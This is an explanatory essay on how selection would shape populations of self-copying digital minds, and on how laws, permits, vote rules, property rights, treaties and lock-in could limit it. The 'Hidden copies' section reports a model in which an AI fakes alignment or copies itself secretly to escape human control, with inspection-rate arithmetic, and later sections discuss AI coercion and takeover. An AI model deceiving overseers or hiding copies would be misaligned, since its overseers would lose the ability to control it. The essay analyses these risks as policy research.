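Suppose that two lineages own equal amounts of hardware and each earns 50% a year on it. Lineage A puts all its income into more hardware and more copies. Lineage B spends a tenth of its income on other things it values, such as art, leisure or help for strangers, so it grows by 45% a year. The gap is 5 percentage points. With continuous growth, the ratio of A to B after t years is e^(0.05 × t), which reaches 99 to 1 when:

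t = ln(99) ÷ 0.05 = 92 years

(If income arrives once a year instead of continuously, B's share takes about 136 years to fall from 50% to 1%.) B is far richer by then than at the start, even though its share is much smaller. The 0.05 is the share of income spent multiplied by the rate of return, so the same spending habit reduces B's share more slowly when returns are lower. At a return of 5% a year, B's share would take about 920 years to fall to 1%.

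Growth of 50% a year could not last for 92 years, because A would become 90 billion billion times larger. Vallstrom adds that each copy takes up space, so a population spreading outwards cannot keep growing by a fixed percentage. B's final share therefore depends on how much room there is to grow. When A has grown by a factor of G, B has grown by a factor of G^0.9.

| A's total growth | A's share | B's share |
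|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 67% | 33% |
| A millionfold | 80% | 20% |
| A trillionfold | 94% | 6% |
| 90 billion billion-fold | 99% | 1% |

If hardware runs out after a millionfold expansion and each lineage keeps what it owns, B still has a fifth of the total. If they instead keep competing for the same computers, B's share keeps shrinking.

Some writers fear that this process would remove most of what we value in minds. Bostrom's *The future of human evolution* (2004) explores scenarios in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every form of being we care about. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests that digital minds might lose goals as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete.

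Selection would remove consciousness only if being conscious put a mind at a disadvantage. A useless but harmless trait might still disappear by chance. Selection for output could also produce very different inner lives. Assadi suggests that digital minds might come to take more joy in their work or to be more afraid of doing it badly. If joy and fear made minds equally productive, an owner interested only in profit would have no reason to prefer either.

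### Why patient lineages might grow equally fast

Lineage B falls behind because it spends resources on art while it is still growing. It could instead reinvest everything until there was nothing left to expand into, and only then make art. Until then it would grow exactly as fast as A, and selection would not favour either. According to Assadi, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, made this argument in 2012, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it the following year.

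Shulman imagined two civilisations spreading through space. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. The first can expand almost as fast as the second and create the happy lives afterwards, because its probes need only a few extra instructions.

*Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) argues that anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves, whatever they want. A person who hopes for a universe of happy people would be foolish to start making people happy while a rival filled the universe with copies of himself.

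Christiano gives two reasons why evolution has not worked this way so far. Animals, including humans, mostly pursue goals that are near in time and space, so the ones that multiplied had direct drives to eat, mate and acquire things. Parents also can't give their children an exact copy of their values. Human organisations have a similar problem. To last, a foundation has to keep hiring, and its aims drift towards those of the people it can hire. Digital minds that planned far ahead and copied themselves exactly would avoid both problems.

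The argument applies only to goals that a lineage can postpone. A lineage that wants to help people who are alive today cannot wait until it has finished expanding. It also cannot postpone following a rule about how to behave while it expands. If it refuses to deceive customers, or to delete copies against their wishes, it gives up some growth every year, as B does for art. The rule may also prevent it from taking profitable opportunities, as Hendrycks argues about AIs that must never break the law.

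However, a cheap rule could survive for a long time. If the rule cost 1% of income instead of 10%, a lineage that followed it and started with half of the hardware would still have 47% after its rival's hardware had grown a millionfold.

### Property, faithful copying and a time to stop

The plan works only if a lineage that saves still owns its savings when it wants to spend them. If rivals can seize its computers, diverting resources from growth and defence to art makes it an easier target, so it may never be able to stop competing. Assadi considers whether such groups could compete hard at first and pursue their own values once defence had become much easier than attack. In a partial precedent, farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the main continents, but people on remote islands such as the Andamans could keep foraging because farmers had no ships that could reach them.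 Assadi thinks it is unclear whether future technology will favour defence or attack.

The lineage must also preserve the goal its expansion was meant to serve. A copy that loses this goal and wants only to expand will grow just as fast, so competition doesn't remove the error. If 1% of a lineage's members lost the goal each year and none recovered it, only 37% would still hold it after a century. Computers can compare stored copies and correct accidental errors, and Assadi thinks advanced AI might preserve complex values indefinitely this way. But error correction doesn't prevent the unintended changes that retraining can cause.

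One reader of Christiano's post objected that minds built to keep their values might be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. But he conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. This is a large concession because the argument applies only to the values that survive the transition.

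Finally, the lineage needs to know when to stop expanding. If it stops too early, it falls behind as B did, and if it always waits a little longer, it never acts on its values. In space, the expansion of the universe might eventually set a deadline. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years it will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, after which no rival could arrive from outside. Lineages competing for computers on Earth would have no such deadline, so each would have to guess whether the next improvement in chips would start another round of growth.

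### Whether long views win

Christiano also argues that selection favours patience. Investors who can wait end up with more wealth than those who spend early. People who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it, or use their political influence on rules that will last for a century. On this view, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those whose predecessors cared what would happen then. He thinks that people's wishes for the near future are mostly about themselves and that their wishes for the distant future are mostly moral, so he expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

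William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss this idea under the heading "Long views win" in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They accept that altruists might save more, because money invested now can help more people later, and might have more children for similar reasons. But they doubt that a concern for doing good would become dominant as a result.

One objection is that patient people can be selfish. Someone might value 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or want to own galaxies the way a collector owns coins. Either person would have as much reason to save as an altruist. The desire for more copies is especially competitive when people can be copied, because the founder already wants to expand the lineage. A patient lineage could also serve a mistaken ideology.

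Wealth also does not reliably make people generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. This is a reason to doubt that whoever gains the most resources will then spend them on others, although billionaires are not a sample of patient altruists.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that people may make the most important decisions before selection has time to work. Suppose that patient savers own 1% of all wealth and reinvest everything they earn, while everyone else spends half of their income. At a return of 5% a year, the savers would need about 184 years to own half of all wealth. At 50% a year, they would need about 18. Fast growth therefore weakens this concern, but patience would still have little effect on decisions made in the first decade.

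The human evidence gives little support to the claim about children. The Amish and Haredim have large families for religious reasons, not out of impartial concern for everyone who will ever live.

### Patient altruists and patient fanatics

*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) tests Christiano's claim with a model in which a group gains share whenever it grows faster than the average. If patient altruists start at 1% of the population and grow at a rate of 1.5 while everyone else grows at 1, they reach 10% after about five units of time and 60% after ten.

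Crawford then adds fanatics, people who also care about the distant future but whose values Christiano would reject. They start at 0.2% and grow at 1.8. The altruists now rise to just over 20% and then decline. When the altruists peak, fanatics already make up about half of the population.

Crawford thinks it implausible that any one fanatical group will keep growing faster than altruists forever, and equally implausible that altruists will always outgrow every such group. The paper's historical examples, which include Nazism and Maoism, spread through recruitment and force. They show that fanatics can gain power quickly, but they provide little evidence of how fast fanatical digital minds would copy themselves.

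Crawford argues that altruists may also hold back from drastic steps that others would take, because they worry more about disasters and are less sure of both the facts and their own moral views. People with short-term aims can shape the distant future without caring about it, for example by changing institutions for their own benefit.

Whether hesitation reduces a lineage's share depends on the danger it avoids. Suppose cautious lineages grow by 45% a year, while reckless ones grow by 50% but each has a 10% chance of being wiped out every year. Starting from a hundred of each, about twelve reckless lineages survive after twenty years. Each is about twice the size of a cautious lineage, but together they have about a quarter as much hardware as the cautious ones. If the yearly risk were below about 3.3%, the reckless lineages would gain share as a group. They would also gain if their failures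 mostly harmed others.

### When selection rewards cooperation

*Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) argues that once one mind can copy itself and pass on a stable design, even minds that don't want to reproduce will have to compete with its descendants for resources. Competition between lineages need not be hostile. The essay adds that evolution often rewards cooperation, and that selection between groups might favour loyalty and companionship.

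Vallstrom gives the most detailed case for cooperation and expects it to apply to AIs as well as animals. Imagine two pairs of equally skilled foragers. In each pair, one forager finds more food than she can use and the other finds nothing. In the first pair, the lucky one shares, and both survive. When their luck reverses, the other returns the favour. In the second pair, nobody shares, and both eventually starve. Sharing works because the last part of a large haul is worth little to the forager who found it but could save the other's life.

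This condition may not hold for digital minds. A forager can eat only so much, whereas a lineage with a windfall can buy more hardware and run more copies. Vallstrom cites experiments in which people cooperate more when more money is at stake, but the results are mixed. In games where a player decides how much of a sum to give away, people gave a smaller share as the sum grew.

Lineages could still gain from sharing risk, even if they can always use more hardware. If a lineage's hardware either doubles or halves each year, with equal chances, a good year and a bad year cancel out, so its typical long-run growth is zero. Two such lineages with independent luck could instead pool their hardware at the end of each year and split it equally. In half of all years, one would double and the other would halve, leaving each with 1.25 times what it had. Their typical growth would rise to about 12%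 a year.

The gain disappears if both lineages have their bad years together, as they might if they depended on the same chips or had the same flaw. Lineages also have an incentive to cheat, because one that accepted help in bad years but shared nothing in good ones would grow faster still. Cooperation between lineages therefore requires repeated interactions and a way to recognise and exclude cheats.

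Cooperation within a lineage is easier because its members can share the same goals. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an owner could save a brain emulation's state at regular intervals and find the state in which it was most productive. The owner could then run a fresh copy from that state for each short task and delete it afterwards. The copies would never be tired or bored. Like Hanson's short-lived ems, they would have to accept deletion, so selection would favour loyalty to the lineage over self-preservation.

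Such loyalty does not make a lineage kind to outsiders. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, points to multicellular organisms and human societies as evidence of a trend towards cooperation alongside competition, but cooperation within a group can also make it more dangerous to others. A tiger's cells cooperate almost perfectly, which makes it a better predator, and copies that willingly accept deletion would similarly make good soldiers against other lineages.

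### When selection rewards aggression

Boudry and Friederich expect unsupervised competition to make AIs selfish, because natural selection produces altruism only under certain conditions, such as close kinship or repeated favours. Those conditions would often be missing between unrelated lineages.

The spread of farming shows how conflict can remove a way of life that people valued. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen this outcome. Greater numbers were enough for the farmers to win, without their being more aggressive by nature. A lineage of digital minds that grew quickly in peacetime would have the same advantage in a war.

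An attacker gains share more easily if it can capture hardware than if it can only destroy it. In the earlier example, suppose that B now spends nothing on art and A spends a tenth of its income on attacking B. A's own growth falls to 45%, while B would grow by 50% if left alone. If the two are the same size, A gains share by capturing more than 2.5% of B's hardware a year, because each captured computer adds to A and subtracts from B. If the attacks only destroy computers, A has to destroy more than 5% a year.

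B could respond by spending a tenth of its own income on defence. If that stopped the attacks completely, both would grow by 45% a year. A third lineage that started at the same size but grew by 50% a year, out of reach of the fighting, would outnumber each of them 99 to 1 after 92 years. Aggression therefore works best when attackers can take hardware intact and no peaceful rival can grow beyond their reach.

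A lineage might also gain by making threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. They think people with good values may be less willing to make such threats and could lose most of what they own to those who do. Caring about others is then a disadvantage even for a lineage that postpones all its spending, because rivals can threaten whatever it cares about. They have less to threaten if a lineage wants only copies of itself. The risk is also smaller if a lineage can convince others that it will never give in, since threatening it would then gain them nothing.

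The table sets out the conditions for lineages that can keep and reinvest what they earn. An owner or a government that chose which minds to copy could favour any of these values.

| Value | Gains share when | Loses share when |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting copies for their own sake | Rivals spend part of their income on other things | Rivals cooperate, or are more productive, and reinvest just as much |
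| Patient goals, whether altruistic, selfish or fanatical | Rivals spend early, property is secure and copies keep the goal | Copies forget the goal, or rivals seize the savings |
| Art, leisure and help for people alive now | They raise productivity or attract paying customers | They use income that rivals reinvest |
| Honesty and other rules about conduct | Customers can check behaviour and will pay for it | Cheating is profitable and hard to detect |
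| Caution | Reckless lineages often destroy themselves | Risks are small, or a rival's early gamble wins permanent control |
| Cooperation with other lineages | Bad luck strikes them at different times and they can exclude cheats | Dealings are one-off, or cheats go unpunished |
| Loyalty to one's own lineage | Copies share goals and can take over one another's work | Copies' goals diverge and some exploit the others |
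| Aggression | Attackers can capture hardware intact at low cost | Defence is cheap, or peaceful rivals grow out of reach |

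## What could limit selection by copying

Laws, property rights and treaties could each stop the fastest-copying lineages from taking over. They act on different terms of the growth factor, which for digital minds becomes:

growth factor = copies per mind × survival × retention + converts

The first term counts the original as well as its new copies. Survival is the share of minds that nobody deletes, and retention is the share that keep their values through retraining. Selection between lineages stops when they all have the same growth factor, even if that factor is large.

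### Bonds and permits

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Some would have far more children than they could support, and the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Digital minds could cause the same problem. Suppose a government divides $1 trillion a year equally among 100 million people, so each gets $10,000. If 10 billion digital minds also qualify, everyone gets $99. A human can't live on that, but it might keep a cheap digital mind running, so the payments could fund more copies.

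A government could limit the first term of the formula by requiring a bond for each new mind, large enough to meet its needs, or by issuing a fixed quota of permits. A bond would slow selection but not stop it. In the earlier example, lineage A grew by 50% a year and lineage B, which spent a tenth of its income on things other than copying, grew by 45%. If a bond made each new copy five times as expensive, A would grow by 10% a year and B by 9%. A would then take about 460 years, rather than 92, to outnumber B by 99 to 1. The bond would also favour minds with few needs, because their bonds would be smaller.

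Permits to copy could stop selection completely if every lineage received them in proportion to its size and used them all. If owners could sell permits, the richest lineages would buy them. If officials decided each application, their preferences would determine which values spread.

Such rules conflict with reproductive freedom. Shulman and Bostrom reply that humans who could reproduce that quickly would probably accept limits, so similar limits on digital minds may be fair. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) compares such limits to campaign finance laws, which restrict billionaires' political speech because of their unusual power. The comparison is weaker for minds that copy themselves slowly or can support all their copies, since these minds would not bankrupt anyone. Governments have also overestimated the danger of population growth. In Hear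 This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says that such fears did great harm through China's one-child policy.

### Votes for copies

A lineage could also use its numbers to win elections. Suppose a million humans and two lineages vote, and all the copies in a lineage support the same party.

| | Party X | Party Y |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 550,000 | 450,000 |
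| Copies in the lineage that supports it | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Total with one vote per copy | 650,000 | 750,000 |
| Total with one vote per lineage | 550,001 | 450,001 |

If each copy gets one vote, Party Y wins because the lineage supporting it can afford more copies, even though 55% of humans voted for X. The other lineage could reverse the result by making another 100,001 copies, and the two lineages would keep adding copies until one ran out of money. Copies would only have to exist on polling day, so an extra vote might cost no more than a day's computing.

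Shulman and Bostrom suggest that copies could share their creator's vote, as in the last row. This rule would prevent a large lineage from using its numbers to rewrite the laws on tax, property and copying in its own favour, but it would not directly change the growth factor.

Vote sharing would not cover minds designed from scratch to support a party, because they are not copies of any voter. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce reliable supporters, a democracy must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. Vote sharing could also become unfair over time, because a copy that has lived its own life for thirty years may disagree with its creator and still have only a thousandth of a vote. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ideas wanted democracy in an em world* sees a similar dilemma, in which a society either severely restricts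 legal copying or leaves most copies without a vote.

### Hidden copies

Limits on copying give AIs a reason to copy themselves in secret. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models human control as a penalty that reduces the number of offspring an AI can have when evaluators judge it to be pursuing its own ends. An AI can avoid the penalty by appearing aligned or by copying itself through channels that humans don't control.

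Inspectors who find and delete hidden copies reduce the survival term. Suppose the law limits growth to 2% a year, a hidden lineage grows by 10% before deletions, and inspectors delete 5% of its minds each year. The hidden lineage still grows by 4.5% a year and gains share. To keep it from gaining share, inspectors would have to delete more than 7.3% a year. If it grew by 10% a day, they would have to delete about 9% of it every day.

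Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor privately owned computers. A digital inspector could search a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and discard its memory of everything else. But encryption might make some copies easier to hide. Punishment may not deter copies that are willing to be deleted, so the law might have to punish their creators instead.

### Property and fixed shares of computing power

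A fixed division of computing power among lineages would keep each lineage's share constant even if copying were free, because extra copies would have to take turns or run more slowly. But the number of minds could still grow, so a country that divided computing power this way would still need a rule about votes.

Ordinary property rights limit selection less. They protect a lineage's survival by preventing rivals from seizing its computers, but they still let lineages buy more computers with their savings. In the earlier example, B lost share to A even though nobody took anything from B.

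Property rights also last only if the strongest owners respect them. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi points out that the other 49 American states could easily defeat Alaska and take its roughly $1 trillion in wealth. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. AIs that owned property would have a similar reason to leave humans' property alone, since any of them might be the next victim. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the rights to own property, make contracts and sue would let humans and AIs benefit from repeated small deals. They expect that without these rights, each side would do best by disabling or destroying the other.

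Assadi describes three cases in which property rights would not protect humans:

- One AI becomes so powerful that it does not need anyone else's trust.
- AIs coordinate so well that they can live together without property rules.
- AIs respect one another's property but not that of humans.

In January 2026 he estimated a 5–10% chance of the rapid self-improvement that could produce the first case. He thinks property rights are safest if AIs join the human economy gradually. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but both are subject to the same laws, and the man keeps his stall. By contrast, the British colonists who took Tasmania shared no legal system with its people.

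AIs that own their earnings can pay for their own copies, which gives AIs that want copies their greatest advantage. Property rights for AIs could make a violent takeover less likely, but they could also speed up peaceful selection unless they came with limits on copying.

A fixed division of resources between humans and digital minds might be easy to agree on if digital minds made the world vastly richer. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that having 0.01% of all resources might be worth more than 90% as much to humans as having everything. To protect that share, people could design a large majority of digital minds to want to uphold it. This would work only if those minds' successors also wanted to uphold it, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is fair to design minds to consent.

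### Agreements between states

Assadi asks whether humanity will choose its future or leave it to competition. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, though such a future could still be good. His main historical example is the spread of farming. A band that preferred foraging could not stop its neighbours from farming, and Stone Age people had no way to agree on a worldwide ban. A company that refused to run ruthless but profitable minds would be in a similar position if its rivals ran them.

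Modern countries keep some rules that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi's example is strict regulation of nuclear power. But he suspects that they can afford such rules because their economies have grown faster than their populations, and cheap copying could make populations grow faster than economies.

Assadi sees three ways to prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could limit copying everywhere, a group of states could limit it by treaty, or defence could become so much easier than attack that states could safely ignore faster-growing rivals. The first two affect how many copies are made, and the third affects survival. Assadi thinks at least one of the three is necessary, so the probability that all are absent gives a minimum probability of an evolutionary future, provided that humanity survives and keeps control of AI. Suppose you think there is a 70% chance of no world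 government, a 60% chance of no strong treaties in that case, and a 50% chance of no defensive advantage if both are missing. The minimum is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. Assadi does not endorse any particular figures.

No state has ever ruled the whole world, but uneven growth might allow one to. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 15% after the Industrial Revolution began there. A similar acceleration could take China or the United States from 15% to 95%.

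Groups can also share a resource without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. Anyone who fished in the wrong spot annoyed the person whose turn it was, so the fishers could enforce the system themselves. Assadi told Hear This Idea that similar arrangements might govern which digital minds people can make. These would be harder to enforce, because a government can't see a copy on another country's server the way a fisher can see a boat in his spot.

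A state that broke the agreement could gain strength quickly. If it let its digital minds grow by 10% a year while the others kept to 2%, its population would double relative to theirs in about nine years. At 10% a day, the doubling would take about a week, which is probably too little time for diplomats to agree on a response.

States could deposit large sums that they would lose if they cheated. They could also jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces the agreement, but each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in it. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write software to verify nuclear disarmament and hide a trick in apparently honest code. The winning program could identify an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side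 could inspect it, but the less skilled side might not be able to build a good enough bot.

### Lock-in

An early decision could end selection before it had much effect. In the example of A and B, B still has 38% of the hardware after ten years. If a law froze the shares at that point, B would keep its 38% for as long as the law lasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse are concerned that the most important decisions may come before selection has time to work, and that concern applies here too.

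MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains how such a law could last. The world's dominant power would train an advanced AI to enforce a constitution, give it control over police and military robots, and store copies of it in several places. If later versions seemed to drift, the original could check them. The constitution could fix each lineage's share of computing power and allow only minds with approved values. Allowing only those minds would push retention close to 100% and remove the variation that selection depends on.

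MacAskill thinks a government could achieve this in stages. Leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how the risk of losing power changes from stage to stage. If it is 10% in every stage, the chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is 35%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each stage, the chance of ruling indefinitely is about 81%.

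Lock-in replaces the danger that competition will favour bad values with the danger that a few people will make bad values permanent. MacAskill argues that people who become world dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. They could design later generations to approve of their rule. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals. Well-meaning founders could also do lasting harm by locking in a moral mistake that their successors would have corrected.

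Bostrom and Shulman therefore advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could stop people from wanting to reverse them. Temporary limits on copying would leave more room to correct mistakes. But the lineages that stand to gain most from copying would keep trying to repeal the limits, and would need to succeed only once.

### Enforcement in space

Existing property rights cover little of what lineages could eventually use, since most of the solar system's resources are not on Earth. Suppose two lineages each own half of Earth's hardware, and one then builds nine times Earth's total elsewhere. Its share rises to 95% without breaking any rule on Earth. Bostrom and Shulman want states to add to the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over these resources.

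Assadi says a world government could assign property in space and confiscate it from owners who broke the rules, but he has little idea how it would enforce those rules. Distance alone makes this difficult, because news from the nearest star takes more than four years to reach Earth and a response takes at least as long to get there. A lineage that grew by 50% a year could become about thirty times larger before the response arrived.

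If star systems are easy to defend, their first owners might keep them indefinitely. Forethought's essay notes that how the systems are allocated would then matter a great deal. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A finders-keepers rule would favour the lineages that expanded fastest until every system had an owner, and would then end selection between systems.

Even a power that controlled all of Earth's descendants might not end competition permanently. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson expects such a power to meet expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years.
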